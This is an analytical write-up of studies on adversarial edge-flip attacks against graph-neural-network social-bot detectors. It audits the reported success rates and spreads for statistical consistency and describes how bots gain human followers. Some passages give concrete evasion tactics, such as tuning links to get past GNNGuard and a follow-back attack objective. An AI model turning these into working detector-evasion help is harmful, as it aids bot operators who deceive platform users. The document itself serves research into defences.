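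| BotSim-24, S-HGN | 55.5 ± 5.6 | 50.4 ± 2.5 | 52.1 ± 2.5 | 88.3 ± 1.3 |

*Success rates in percent, from Mukherjee and colleagues.*

Success rates across the datasets follow the order that the bots' degrees suggest. On Cresci-15 the attacks are practically tied. A first link to a human is a large change for an isolated bot, and perhaps almost any human would work. A random attack would have been the obvious test of this, but the unconstrained results don't include one.

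The rates on TwiBot-22 are more than twice those on the citation networks in the benchmark. Several differences could contribute to this gap. The benchmark deliberately includes the targets that are hardest to flip, while the TwiBot-22 targets are random bots with only a few edges each. The detectors also perform poorly on TwiBot-22, with an F1 of at most 0.58, so they may detect many of the bots by only a narrow margin. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and the high rates aren't evidence that detectors of this kind are more fragile than GNNs in general.

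The BotSim-24 results are harder to explain. A typical bot in that dataset has around 19 edges, and the detectors reach an F1 above 0.9, yet changing one edge changes the prediction for about half of the targets. In the benchmark, predictions for nodes with 14 or 15 edges rarely changed, even with what were probably larger budgets. BotRGCN averages incoming and outgoing edges separately, which may partly explain this. If a bot has no incoming edges, the first one added determines the entire average for that direction, however many outgoing edges the bot has. But GAT ignores direction, and its success rates are about the same.

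#### GOttack's lead on BotSim-24

On BotSim-24, GOttack beats the next-best attack by 38 percentage points against GAT and by 33 against S-HGN. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, even in a single run of 50 targets.

It is also hard to see how GOttack could gain such large leads over Nettack against GAT and S-HGN, since it scores edge flips the same way but has fewer to choose from. To gain 38 points, its list would have to exclude a great many flips that score well on the surrogate but fail on the detector. GAT and S-HGN both use attention, so they might give an unusually large weight to a new neighbour with distinctive features, and accounts at the end of a chain might be more distinctive. That could also explain why GOttack has no such lead against BotRGCN, which doesn't use attention. But BotSim-24 probably has few such accounts, and Nettack should also find the most distinctive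 ones.

A mistake in the runs or in the table would explain the pattern equally well. Repeating these two experiments while recording which accounts each attack links to would probably show which explanation is right. Until then, the two results are weak support for GOttack.

### Five flips, and the effect of GNNGuard

With five flips, the undefended BotRGCN fails on more than 92% of targets in every dataset. The table also shows how GNNGuard changes the results on TwiBot-22.

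| Attack | Cresci-15, five flips | BotSim-24, five flips | TwiBot-22, five flips | TwiBot-22 with GNNGuard, one flip | TwiBot-22 with GNNGuard, five flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 99.5 ± 9.4 | 97.8 ± 9.0 | 94.2 ± 1.1 | 41.7 ± 3.2 | 58.5 ± 8.3 |
| FGA | 97.6 ± 12.4 | 98.2 ± 3.0 | 96.1 ± 7.2 | 47.0 ± 4.8 | 60.5 ± 8.2 |
| PR-BCD | 98.7 ± 5.3 | 92.5 ± 3.6 | 94.1 ± 2.7 | 49.7 ± 19.2 | 66.1 ± 21.7 |
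| GOttack | 99.3 ± 17.2 | 96.9 ± 7.7 | 99.6 ± 6.2 | 54.9 ± 10.6 | 76.0 ± 7.8 |

*Success rates against BotRGCN in percent, from Mukherjee and colleagues.*

The largest change is on BotSim-24, where four more flips raise the rates from 51–57% to 92–98%. Rates this close to 100% leave almost no room for the attacks to differ, so results with five flips on an undefended detector are of little use for ranking them.

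Mukherjee and colleagues set GNNGuard to delete edges with a similarity score below 0.1 and apply it to each edge type separately, so that the remaining edges keep their types. On TwiBot-22, GNNGuard lowers the success rate of a single edge flip by 25 to 38 percentage points. An attack meant to make a bot look human tends to link it to a human with very different features, and GNNGuard removes edges of that kind.

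GNNGuard lowers BotRGCN's F1 on TwiBot-22 from 0.58 to 0.52, probably because real links between bots and humans also join dissimilar accounts. In an extreme case from the benchmark, GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon, after which no attack succeeded on any target. Rewiring edges can't fool a detector that discards them, so some of the protection on TwiBot-22 may come from the detector using the graph less.

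On Cresci-15, GNNGuard lowers the success rate of one-flip attacks by only two to five percentage points. On BotSim-24, it makes little difference to the one-flip rate, and five-flip attacks still succeed on 75–86% of targets. These attacks were not adapted to the defence. A bot operator who suspected the platform used GNNGuard could restrict the search to human accounts whose features resemble the bot's.

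The other two defences in the study give less consistent results. GRAND, which randomly drops nodes during training, lowers Nettack's one-flip success on TwiBot-22 from 80% to 69% but raises FGA's from 72% to 81%. RobustGCN, which represents each account as a probability distribution, lowers PR-BCD's success to 62% but raises Nettack's to 85%. With spreads of up to 23 points, it's hard to tell whether either defence has any effect here.

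### Time and memory

Both studies measured how long the attacks take with a budget of one. The table gives seconds.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Cresci-15 | BotSim-24 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.4 | 13.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Nettack | 19.7 | 424 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| PR-BCD | 159 | 174 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| GOttack | 8.1 | 154 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 854 |

The first two columns, from Ngo and colleagues, are totals for 50 targets. The other three come from Mukherjee and colleagues, and it is less clear how many targets each time covers. BotSim-24 is about the size of Cora, and the times for FGA, Nettack and GOttack are nearly the same on both graphs, which suggests they are totals for 50 targets. PR-BCD is about 75 times faster on BotSim-24 than on Cora, which suggests its time is for one target. If so, the bot study makes PR-BCD look much faster than the other attacks, although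 it is the slowest on small graphs.

FGA is the fastest of the four attacks throughout. Nettack takes less time on TwiBot-22 than on the two small datasets because on TwiBot-22 it searches a two-step neighbourhood instead of the whole graph.

GOttack took 854 seconds on TwiBot-22, probably almost all of it spent counting orbits, because the rest of the method resembles Nettack, which took 1.4 seconds. The attacker has to count orbits only once per graph, so the average over 50 targets is about 17 seconds each. A bot operator could spare that time, but the follow graph of a live network changes constantly, so the counts go out of date.

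Without subgraphs, Nettack and GOttack become very slow on large graphs. On OGB-Arxiv, Nettack took about 1,260 seconds to search for one flip at one target, and GOttack took about 615. At those rates, 50 targets would take about 17 hours with Nettack and 9 with GOttack. PR-BCD needed 13 seconds per target, and FGA's full matrix didn't fit in memory. The speed ranking therefore reverses between small and large graphs, as the methods would suggest, and PR-BCD is faster only at a scale where the bot study used a subgraph instead of the full graph.

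The memory figures for TwiBot-22 are harder to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues report 9.2 GB of graphics memory for FGA and about 6 GB for each of the other three, but 20.8 GB for a random attack, which has nothing to compute. The measurements must include a lot besides the attack, such as loading the graph and the detector. In the benchmark on Cora, where the overhead is smaller, Nettack and GOttack used about 65 MB each, PR-BCD 195 MB and FGA 331 MB.

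### Is the ranking real?

Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and detector, one edge flip succeeds on 85.8% of targets for GOttack, 77.2% for Nettack, 74.1% for PR-BCD and 73.8% for FGA. Excluding the two BotSim-24 rows with unusual GOttack results for all four attacks leaves GOttack and Nettack roughly tied, at 84.6% and 83.6%, with the other two between 80% and 81%.

The most consistent remaining pattern is on TwiBot-22, where Nettack and GOttack beat FGA and PR-BCD by 3 to 12 points against all three detectors. Scoring each flip exactly may give them a real advantage, since gradient estimates are least accurate for targets with few edges. The three results are weaker evidence than three separate tests would be, because the attacks choose their flips on the same kind of surrogate whichever detector they face. Most of the other differences between attacks are smaller than the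 reported spread.

#### Spreads that are too large

The spread itself is unreliable. With five flips on Cresci-15, GOttack's success rate is given as 99.33 ± 17.24. Suppose the runs have success rates $r_1,\dots,r_n$ between 0 and 100, with mean $m$. Since no rate exceeds 100, $r_i^2\le100\,r_i$, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2-m^2\;\le\;100m-m^2=m(100-m)$$

For $m=99.33$, the standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{99.33\times0.67}\approx8.2$, less than half the reported value. Reaching 8.2 would take about 150 runs, with one failing on every target and all the others succeeding on every target. With few runs the limit is much lower. The success rates of $n$ runs fall short of 100% by a total of only $0.67n$ points, so the sample standard deviation can be at most $0.67\sqrt n$, or about 1.2 for three runs and 1.5 for five. The reported value is also too large to be a standard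 error, which can't exceed 0.67.

Three other spreads in the unconstrained results against BotRGCN break the same limit:

| Result | Reported | Largest possible spread |
|---|---|---|
| GOttack, Cresci-15, one flip | 98.54 ± 12.40 | 12.0 |
| Nettack, Cresci-15, five flips | 99.45 ± 9.40 | 7.4 |
| Nettack, TwiBot-22 with RobustGCN, five flips | 96.78 ± 19.05 | 17.7 |

Others are possible only on paper. GOttack's 99.55 ± 6.16 on TwiBot-22 would require more than 180 runs.

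#### Spreads and averages that don't fit 50 targets

Some reported standard deviations are too small to be possible. With 50 targets, each run's success rate is a multiple of 2 percentage points. The BOCLOAK attack's average on Cresci-15 is 99.34, so some runs must have reached 100 and others 98 or less. The standard deviation must therefore be at least $\sqrt{1.34\times0.66}\approx0.94$, but the reported value is 0.29.

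The averages have a similar problem. Several of BOCLOAK's own results look like averages over three runs of 50 targets each. Runs of 84%, 88% and 88%, for example, would give the reported 86.67 ± 2.31. The average of three such runs must be a multiple of two thirds of a percentage point, but only one of the 36 one-flip results for the four older attacks fits, Nettack's 94.67% on Cresci-15. Perhaps the experimenters used more runs for these attacks, or left out targets on which an attack crashed, but then the rates for different attacks don't cover the same bots. The benchmark passes this kind of check, since every one-flip rate quoted above for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 750.

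Even if the reported spreads are correct, they might understate the uncertainty. If each run drew 50 new bots, sampling alone would make a success rate of around 80% vary by about 5.7 points between runs. The reported spreads against GAT and S-HGN on TwiBot-22 are between 1.2 and 2.6 points. The runs may have reused the same bots, in which case the spreads reflect differences in training but not the variation from sampling different bots.

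The January preprint also shows signs of haste. In a table of constrained results, the spreads for the random attack on S-HGN are still printed as the placeholder "x.xx". PR-BCD's spread on Cresci-15 is 8.36 in one table and 8.26 in another. Because of these problems, a difference of a few points between two attacks carries almost no information, and even larger differences need checking against the raw results, though none of this proves that the success rates are wrong.

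#### Shared authors, and the ICML version

All four GOttack authors also co-wrote both comparisons, the benchmark and the bot study. The benchmark does not obviously favour GOttack. It ranks GOttack behind Nettack overall and criticises the original GOttack evaluation for using fixed hyperparameters and neglecting high-degree targets. GOttack does best in the bot study, which has not been independently replicated. That study also tested its authors' own new attack, so they had less reason to look closely at how the older attacks ranked.

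Mukherjee and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract repeats the preprint's two headline figures for BOCLOAK, up to 80.13% higher success and 99.80% less graphics memory. It gives no success rates for the individual attacks, so it doesn't show whether the final paper corrects the impossible spreads.

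## Success rates when the bot cannot make humans follow it

The four attacks succeeded far less often when Mukherjee and colleagues barred them from adding edges that make a human follow the bot. With one edge flip against BotRGCN, success rates fell from 95–99% to about 4% on Cresci-15, and from 72–84% to 4–9% on TwiBot-22.

### Which flips an operator can make

Mukherjee and colleagues call a set of edits feasible if it stays within the budget, changes only the target's own edges and passes a plausibility test. The test covers the direction of each follow and whether the two accounts' ages are compatible. For the older attacks, the only rule Mukherjee and colleagues state is the ban on new human followers. Yang and colleagues also cite limited control over accounts as a reason existing graph attacks don't carry over directly to bots.

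A flip at the target can change either the target's own follow or the other account's follow, and the other account is either a human or a bot:

| Flip | Other account is human | Other account is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| target starts following it | allowed | allowed |
| target stops following it | allowed | allowed |
| it starts following the target | forbidden | allowed if it is a helper bot |
| it stops following the target | allowed, since the target can block it | allowed |

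The edge-copying step in BOCLOAK skips new followers labelled human but accepts any labelled bot, although the bots in these datasets belonged to many different operators. A real operator could use only their own bots. Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that a platform that flags one bot may then ban the accounts connected to it, a risk that the success rate doesn't measure.

### The seven-account example with directions

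The rule depends on who follows whom, so the edges in the seven-account graph need directions. Suppose that T follows H1, B1 follows T, B2 follows B1, H2 and H4 follow H1, and H3 follows H2. There are now twelve possible flips at T instead of six, and the rule forbids the four that would make H1, H2, H3 or H4 follow T.

If the detector ignores edge direction, the rule does not limit the attacker, because T can follow H2 to create the same link as H2 following T. Every undirected flip in the earlier sections therefore has a permitted version.

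The rule matters for a detector that treats the accounts a user follows and the user's followers separately. In this simplified version of BotRGCN, an account's new value in each layer is the average of three numbers: its own value, the average value of the accounts it follows and the average value of its followers. If an account follows no one or has no followers, the corresponding average counts as zero. T's final score is 0.296 before any flip, and the table shows its score after each flip.

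| Other account | Change T's follow of it | Change its follow of T |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | add: 0.648 | delete: −0.148 |
| B2 | add: 0.648 | add: 0.241 |
| H1 | delete: 0.556 | add: 0.111 (forbidden) |
| H2 | add: 0.259 | add: −0.093 (forbidden) |
| H3 | add: 0.315 | add: −0.037 (forbidden) |
| H4 | add: 0.315 | add: −0.037 (forbidden) |

Three of the four forbidden flips get T labelled human, but only one of the eight allowed flips does. T's only follower is a bot, so adding one human follower moves its follower average from +1 to 0. T already follows a human, so following more humans barely helps. Even if T followed every human in a much larger network, its score couldn't fall below 0.111.

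The result depends on the initial direction of the follows. If every follow in the graph ran the other way, T would follow a bot and have a human follower, and it could evade detection by following H2, H3 or H4. The rule therefore hinders only bots whose followers reveal them as bots. It should also make little difference to a bot with no edges, because in this model the bot's first follow has the same effect as its first follower.

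### Results on Cresci-15 and TwiBot-22

The tables give success rates in percent against BotRGCN without a defence. Mukherjee and colleagues published no unconstrained rates for three flips.

**Cresci-15**

| Attack | One flip, any edge | One flip, constrained | Three flips, constrained | Five flips, constrained | Five flips, any edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 8.7 ± 5.0 | 8.0 ± 10.6 | 12.0 ± 5.3 | – |
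| Nettack | 94.7 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 10.5 | 22.4 ± 3.2 | 99.5 |
| FGA | 96.9 | 4.0 ± 2.4 | 12.7 ± 3.2 | 21.9 ± 2.7 | 97.6 |
| PR-BCD | 96.4 | 4.1 ± 3.1 | 12.0 ± 2.1 | 20.8 ± 2.0 | 98.7 |
| GOttack | 98.5 | 3.6 ± 2.3 | 12.9 ± 2.5 | 22.5 ± 3.6 | 99.3 |

**TwiBot-22**

| Attack | One flip, any edge | One flip, constrained | Three flips, constrained | Five flips, constrained | Five flips, any edge |
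|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 5.1 ± 6.1 | 5.7 ± 2.3 | 11.3 ± 8.1 | – |
| Nettack | 79.8 | 9.3 ± 3.1 | 10.2 ± 2.8 | 14.2 ± 2.0 | 94.2 |
| FGA | 71.9 | 4.0 ± 2.0 | 8.2 ± 2.8 | 11.3 ± 7.1 | 96.1 |
| PR-BCD | 75.8 | 8.7 ± 2.3 | 15.1 ± 7.1 | 24.7 ± 5.7 | 94.1 |
| GOttack | 84.3 | 6.9 ± 3.3 | 3.1 ± 1.1 | 10.6 ± 2.2 | 99.6 |

Attack success rates also fall sharply against GAT and S-HGN. With five constrained edge flips, no attack succeeds on more than 20% of targets against either detector on these two datasets.

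On Cresci-15, the four attacks are again too close to rank. On TwiBot-22, PR-BCD leads by about ten percentage points at five flips. This lead is suggestive at best, because it is the largest gap among many comparisons and may rest on only two runs. PR-BCD's spread of 5.66 is exactly what two runs of 50 targets would give if they differed by eight points. If there were only two runs, PR-BCD changed the detector's label for about 25 bots out of 100, and Nettack for about 14. If the lead is real, it could reflect PR-BCD's method, since choosing flips together should help when no single permitted flip is strong enough.

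#### Random edits

With one edge flip on Cresci-15, random edits succeed on 8.7% of targets, about twice the rate of any of the four attacks. That rate is consistent with 13 successes across three runs of 50 targets, while a 4% rate would mean about six. There is therefore no sign that choosing the edge carefully helps, but the results don't show that the attacks are worse than random edits, because a gap of seven bots could easily be chance.

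At five flips, all four attacks beat random edits on Cresci-15 by 9 to 11 points. On TwiBot-22, PR-BCD beats random edits by 13 points and Nettack by 3, while FGA and GOttack are level with random edits or slightly behind.

An attack that searches the permitted flips for the best one should normally beat a random choice, so the results would make more sense if the attacks had searched all flips and the experimenters had removed the forbidden ones afterwards. Nettack, for example, might select a new human follower for the target, and the experimenters would then remove that edge, leaving the graph unchanged. A random edit would be permitted more often. Mukherjee and colleagues don't explain at which stage they applied the rule to the older attacks.

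#### Is the ban on human followers enough to explain the drop?

The drop on Cresci-15 is larger than the rule seems to explain. Most bots in the dataset have no edges, but under the rule they can still follow any human. In the simplified model above, following a human works as well as gaining a human follower, yet the real attacks almost always fail.

Success rates against GAT fall from about 95% to about 8%, just as far as those against BotRGCN, although GAT has no separate weights for following and being followed. BotRGCN may have learned to give little weight to whom an account follows, which would be reasonable on Cresci-15, where some of the bots are fake followers, but this would not explain the fall for GAT.

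The way the software stores a follow could explain both results. Mukherjee and colleagues use PyTorch Geometric, a library that by default sends messages from the first account of an edge to the second. If the graph stores T following H2 only as an edge from T to H2, H2 receives T's vector and T receives nothing. Following a human would then barely change T's score, whatever the detector had learned. BotRGCN's published formula uses the accounts on both sides of a follow, but the code may not. Alternatively, the attacks may have treated each link as mutual, and the rule may have rejected the whole link because it included a human following the bot.

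An easy way to tell these explanations apart would be to make each bot without edges follow one human and measure how far the detector's score moves. If it doesn't move, the low success rates reflect how the graph was stored and are weak evidence of how well the detector resists an operator.

#### Why BOCLOAK keeps its success rate

When the bot cannot make humans follow it, BOCLOAK still flips 99% of targets on Cresci-15 and 87% on TwiBot-22 with a budget of one. It finds a bot that the detector already misses and copies that bot's neighbourhood to the target, leaving out the human followers. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing edges better overcomes the constraint.

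However, before BOCLOAK edits any edges, it also copies all time-independent features, including profile and text features, from the misclassified bot to the target. The four older attacks may not edit features. Mukherjee and colleagues don't test BOCLOAK without this step, so its lead could come largely from giving the target a profile that the detector is known to accept.

The edge budgets don't match either. BOCLOAK's code compares only the number of added edges with the budget. In the study's worked example from TwiBot-22, BOCLOAK removes the target's five edges and adds four new ones. That is nine flips by the usual definition, but the code counts only four, which is within the budget of five. These differences make BOCLOAK's result a poor guide to what a few permitted edge flips can achieve.

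### Do human followers mislead the detector?

The claim that a single human follower misleads BotRGCN in 81.50% of cases doesn't match the counts behind it. Of the TwiBot-22 bots with at least one human follower, BotRGCN misclassified 4,590 (71%) and classified 1,885 correctly. The closest ratio in the counts is 4,590 out of 5,626, or 81.6%, where 5,626 is the sum of those 4,590 bots and the 1,036 misclassified bots that follow a human. That ratio would describe which kind of human link misclassified bots have, not how often a human follower leads to a mistake.

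Even 71% means little without the share of all bots that BotRGCN misses, which Mukherjee and colleagues don't report. The F1 score gives a rough limit. If precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) were perfect, the share of bots caught would be

$$\text{recall}=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}=\frac{0.58}{1.42}\approx0.41$$

Lower precision would require higher recall to give the same F1, so BotRGCN misses at most 59% of the bots it was scored on, assuming the score is for the bot class. Bots with human followers therefore probably evade it more often than average, by at least 12 percentage points if the counts cover the same accounts.

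That is still only a correlation, and it isn't specific to having human followers. BotRGCN missed a slightly higher share of the bots that follow a human, and any bot can follow one. If these shares reflected cause and effect, making a detected bot follow one person should often help it evade detection. But in the constrained experiments, flipping a single edge succeeded on less than 10% of targets.

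The comparison between the two settings is better evidence because the experimenters changed the graph and measured the result. On TwiBot-22, allowing human followers raises GOttack's one-flip success from 7% to 84%. If the experimenters changed nothing else, most of that increase must come from human followers that the attack chose. But if the rule against adding human followers also discarded permitted follows, or the stored graph made those follows ineffective, part of the increase has another cause.

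### Bots that did gain human followers

The constrained setting assumes that no human will follow the target during the attack. This assumption seems too strict, because far more bots in TwiBot-22 have a human follower than a bot follower. Researchers have also run bots on live platforms and counted the people who connected with them.

*The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) describes 102 bots that ran on Facebook for eight weeks and sent 8,570 friend requests. The Register (2011) reports that 976 people accepted in the first round, about 19% of those asked. The bots then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those people, and 2,079 (59%) accepted. Having a friend in common made acceptance about three times as likely.

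The overall success rate across the two rounds was 36%, although Boshmaf and colleagues describe rates of "up to 80%". Facebook's defences blocked 20% of the bots' accounts because users had reported them as spam.

These rates probably overstate what would happen on Twitter. A Facebook friendship is mutual and starts with a request that the other person has to answer, whereas a bot on Twitter can follow someone who never responds.

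Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues (2014), in *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, ran 120 Twitter bots for a month. The bots gained 4,999 follows, an average of about 42 each, from 1,952 different users, some of whom may have been automated themselves. Twitter detected 31% of the bots. Among bots aimed at a random group of users, those that followed and posted more often gained the most follows.

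Freitas and colleagues also used helper bots. All the bots assigned to the same group of users followed each other at the start, so none had an empty follower list. They otherwise avoided linking to spammers and fake accounts, because such links could make Twitter suspicious.

The bots in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017) chose people who seemed likely to follow them back. Each bot followed roughly 100 to 200 accounts a day that had few followers or the word "followback" in their profile. After 24 hours, it unfollowed those that hadn't followed back. Later, every bot followed everyone in the target area who had followed any of the bots back. The bots gained a large following that grew throughout the experiment.

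None of these experiments is recent, and the rates could be quite different today. They also didn't test whether the new followers would let a bot evade a graph-based detector. People who advertise that they follow back may look rather like bots, in which case they would help the bot less than the humans an attacker would choose. Still, the experiments show that bots ordinarily gain some human followers, which the constrained setting treats as impossible.

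A budget of five edges is also small, since the bots in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* made more than twenty times as many new follows every day. In a separate experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues inserted a new bot into the graph and gave it random edges but no human followers. Against BotRGCN, 33% of these bots passed as human on Cresci-15 and 37% on TwiBot-22 with up to five edges. With 20 edges, 97% passed on both. These rates may not apply to bots that the detector has already caught, because the inserted bots were new accounts, but they show that a bot can evade detection without human followers.

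### What a probabilistic follow-back rule would change

A more realistic rule would let the target follow any human $h$, who would then follow back with some probability $q_h$. In the constrained setting, every $q_h$ is 0. The unconstrained setting is more permissive than setting every $q_h$ to 1, because its attacker can gain a human follower without following that person first.

If the target follows $k$ people who decide independently and each follow back with probability $q$, the chance of gaining at least one follower is $1-(1-q)^k$. The table uses the two Facebook acceptance rates and a much lower 2% rate chosen only for illustration.

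| Follow-back probability | 1 follow | 5 follows | 20 follows | 100 follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 19% | 19% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 59% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On TwiBot-22, the four attacks succeed on 78% of targets on average with one unconstrained flip. If any human follower worked as well as the one an attack would choose, a bot that followed five people at a 19% follow-back rate would fool BotRGCN about 51% of the time, compared with 11–25% for five flips in the constrained setting. That assumption is optimistic, because the people who follow back won't usually be the ones the attack would have picked. At a 2% follow-back rate, following five people would succeed about 7% of the time, but following 100 would succeed 68% of the time. The number of follows could therefore matter more than the attack's choice of edges.

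The rule would also change which accounts an attack should choose. Instead of the lowest margin after a guaranteed flip, it could look for the lowest expected margin:

$$\min_h\Big[(1-q_h)\,M(G+T\to h)+q_h\,M(G+T\leftrightarrow h)\Big]$$

Here $M(G+T\to h)$ is the target's margin if only the target follows $h$, and $M(G+T\leftrightarrow h)$ is its margin if $h$ follows back. Nettack and GOttack could compute both margins directly with a surrogate that handles edge direction. FGA and PR-BCD could estimate them by giving the uncertain follow-back a fractional weight of $q_h$, though the score on that graph isn't the same as the average score over the possible outcomes.

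In the seven-account graph, following H2 leaves T's score at 0.259. If H2 follows back, the score falls to −0.019 and T passes as human. A follow-back from H3 or H4 leaves the score at 0.093, so T is still classified as a bot. T could then unfollow that person, which would lower the score to −0.037 if the person kept following T. The order of actions therefore matters, but none of the four attacks accounts for it.

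The humans who would help the bot most may also be the least likely to follow it back. Nettack and GOttack tend to choose accounts with few links, but Graham Cluley's *Socialbot Network finds it easy to harvest data from Facebook users* reports that people with more friends were more likely to accept one of the Facebook bots. An attack that took $q_h$ into account would probably choose accounts with few links less often.

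If mutual connections make people more likely to accept the bot, the values of $q_h$ change during the attack, and an early follow may be worthwhile mainly because it raises the chance that others accept. Methods that choose one flip at a time could update the probabilities after each response, but they would still undervalue that early follow because they look only one step ahead.

An experiment with this rule should budget the operator's actions instead of edge flips, because a follow and a follow-back are two flips but the operator performs only one action. It would also need to simulate the responses many times for each target and report the average success rate. The share of bots' follows that humans returned in TwiBot-22 could give a first estimate of $q_h$, although a single snapshot of the graph doesn't show who followed first.

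## Why some attacks flip no bots on BotSim-24

When they could not add new human followers, Nettack and FGA failed to get any BotSim-24 bot past the undefended BotRGCN, even with five edge flips. The most likely reason is that the edges a bot can still add on this dataset give the detector almost no evidence that an account is human. Nobody has tested this directly, and some of the published figures that seem relevant can't be right.

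### The zero results

The edges in BotSim-24 record interactions on Reddit, so the ban in effect stops humans from replying to the bot. Mukherjee and colleagues report these success rates, in percent, under the ban and without a defence:

| Attack | BotRGCN, one flip | BotRGCN, three flips | BotRGCN, five flips | GAT, one to five flips | S-HGN, one to five flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.5–8.8 | 4.7–8.0 |
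| FGA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.8–8.6 | 5.7–8.9 |
| PR-BCD | 2.00 ± 2.00 | 1.00 ± 1.41 | 2.67 ± 1.15 | 7.3–9.4 | 5.2–8.5 |
| GOttack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 7.1–10.7 | 4.4–7.1 |
| Random | 3.03 ± 2.06 | 2.00 ± 5.29 | 5.00 ± 3.46 | 3.3–4.2 | 2.9–5.8 |

PR-BCD isn't clearly better than the attacks that scored zero. Its one-flip result is consistent with three runs of 50 targets in which it flipped zero, one and two bots, for a total of three out of 150. If PR-BCD and Nettack were equally good and had three successes between them, PR-BCD would have all three about one time in eight. GOttack's 2.00 ± 0.00 means it flipped exactly one bot in every run, perhaps the same one each time.

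The paper's main table gives FGA a rate of 54.98% against the GRAND defence with one flip, but the appendix gives 0.00%. The main table's figure was probably copied from the wrong row, since BOCLOAK's rate in the same column is also 54.98%. The appendix also gives FGA a rate of zero against GRAND with three and five flips, and an attack is unlikely to fall from 55% to zero when its budget grows.

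### What zero out of 50 can show

An attack with a low success rate can easily miss on all 50 targets. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx0.058$$

At 95% confidence, flipping none of 50 bots is compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 6%. If three runs flipped none of 150 different bots in total, the limit would fall to 2%. If every run used the same 50 bots, the limit stays near 6%, because we learn little about other bots by repeating an attack on the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the number of runs or whether each run drew new targets.

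With one flip, the zeros on BotSim-24 may be due to chance. FGA succeeded on only 4% of targets on the other two datasets under the same ban, and an attack with that success rate would miss all 50 targets 13% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation at five flips, where FGA's success rate on TwiBot-22 is 11.3% and an attack with that rate would miss all 50 bots only about 0.25% of the time. The main question is therefore why extra flips help on the other datasets but barely help on BotSim-24.

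### Random edits, and figures that repeat

In the published results, random edits flip 2–5% of targets, while Nettack and FGA flip none. This difference looks like the best clue available. For any target, the best permitted edge edit can't do worse than a random one, so an attack that could test edits on the detector itself would match or beat random edits. If guided attacks do worse, either the surrogate model they use to choose edits is a poor guide to the detector, or their edits are never applied to the graph.

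But the figures for random edits are unreliable. An average of 3.03% isn't possible with fewer than 29 runs of 50 targets. The three-flip result, 2.00 ± 5.29, would need at least seven runs, because success rates can't fall below zero. It also closely resembles a result from another dataset. The table compares random edits against BotRGCN:

| Defence | BotSim-24, three flips | Cresci-15, five flips |
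|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 ± 5.29 | 12.00 ± 5.29 |
| GNNGuard | 2.00 ± 2.00 | 12.00 ± 2.00 |
| GRAND | 2.67 ± 4.16 | 12.67 ± 4.16 |
| RobustGCN | 8.67 ± 4.16 | 18.67 ± 4.16 |

All four averages differ by exactly 10, and all four spreads are identical. Some of the three-flip results for GAT repeat in a similar way. GOttack has the same four spreads on BotSim-24 as on Cresci-15, and only one of its averages differs, by exactly 1. FGA's spreads on BotSim-24 match PR-BCD's on Cresci-15, as do two of the averages, and the other two differ by exactly 2 and 5. Separate experiments on different datasets wouldn't produce these patterns.

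Three runs of 50 targets can produce the Cresci-15 figure without a defence, 12.00 ± 5.29, but only if their success rates are 8%, 10% and 18% or 6%, 14% and 16%. Matching the BotSim-24 figure would mean subtracting 10 points from every rate in one of these sets, which gives a negative success rate in either case. The BotSim-24 figure therefore can't come from three runs, and the Cresci-15 figure is more likely to be the original.

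I don't know how this happened, but somebody could have made a mistake filling in the tables. The random result for three flips is unusable, and the GAT results on BotSim-24 need checking against the raw data before anyone relies on them. So does the apparent contrast between BotRGCN, where the attacks fail completely, and GAT, where they sometimes work.

Part of the comparison with random edits still holds. The five-flip rate of 5.00 ± 3.46% is consistent with four runs totaling 10 successes in 200 attempts. The five-flip results for the three defended versions of BotRGCN are also consistent with whole numbers of bots. If each result comes from three runs, random edits flipped 9 of 450 targets on those versions, FGA flipped 5 and Nettack flipped none. Random edits may do slightly better than Nettack, but they aren't clearly better than FGA.

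### Dilution in a dense neighbourhood

A bot with many neighbours should be harder to disguise by adding one more. If a detector averages over neighbours, a new neighbour of an account with $d$ edges makes up $1/(d+1)$ of the average. At the average bot degree in each dataset, this share is 82% on Cresci-15, 22% on TwiBot-22 and 5% on BotSim-24.

Mukherjee and colleagues similarly suggest that density adds redundancy to local neighbourhoods. They also argue that density leaves an attacker fewer plausible changes, but this is hard to believe, because a bot with 19 edges in a network of 2,907 accounts can still link to nearly 2,900 others or delete any of its 19 edges.

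Degree does seem to matter elsewhere. In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues found that attacks are less effective on nodes with many edges, and they attributed this to the nodes' "richer neighborhood context."

On BotSim-24, however, a single flip without the ban still fooled BotRGCN on 51–57% of targets. Dilution was just as strong in that experiment.

The larger budgets allow a rough check of the dilution explanation. Five new edges at a bot with 19 make up 21% of the average, about the same share as one new edge on TwiBot-22. If dilution were the main difference between the datasets, five flips on BotSim-24 should work about as well as one flip on TwiBot-22. Instead, they work less well under the ban (0–3% against 4–9%) and better without it (92–98% against 72–84%), which dilution alone can't explain.

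Newly inserted bots start with no neighbours, so the experiment with them removes almost all dilution. The table shows the percentage of these bots that BotRGCN labelled human after they received random edges, none from human followers.

| Random edges | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| up to 3 | 22.0 | 25.3 | 4.0 |
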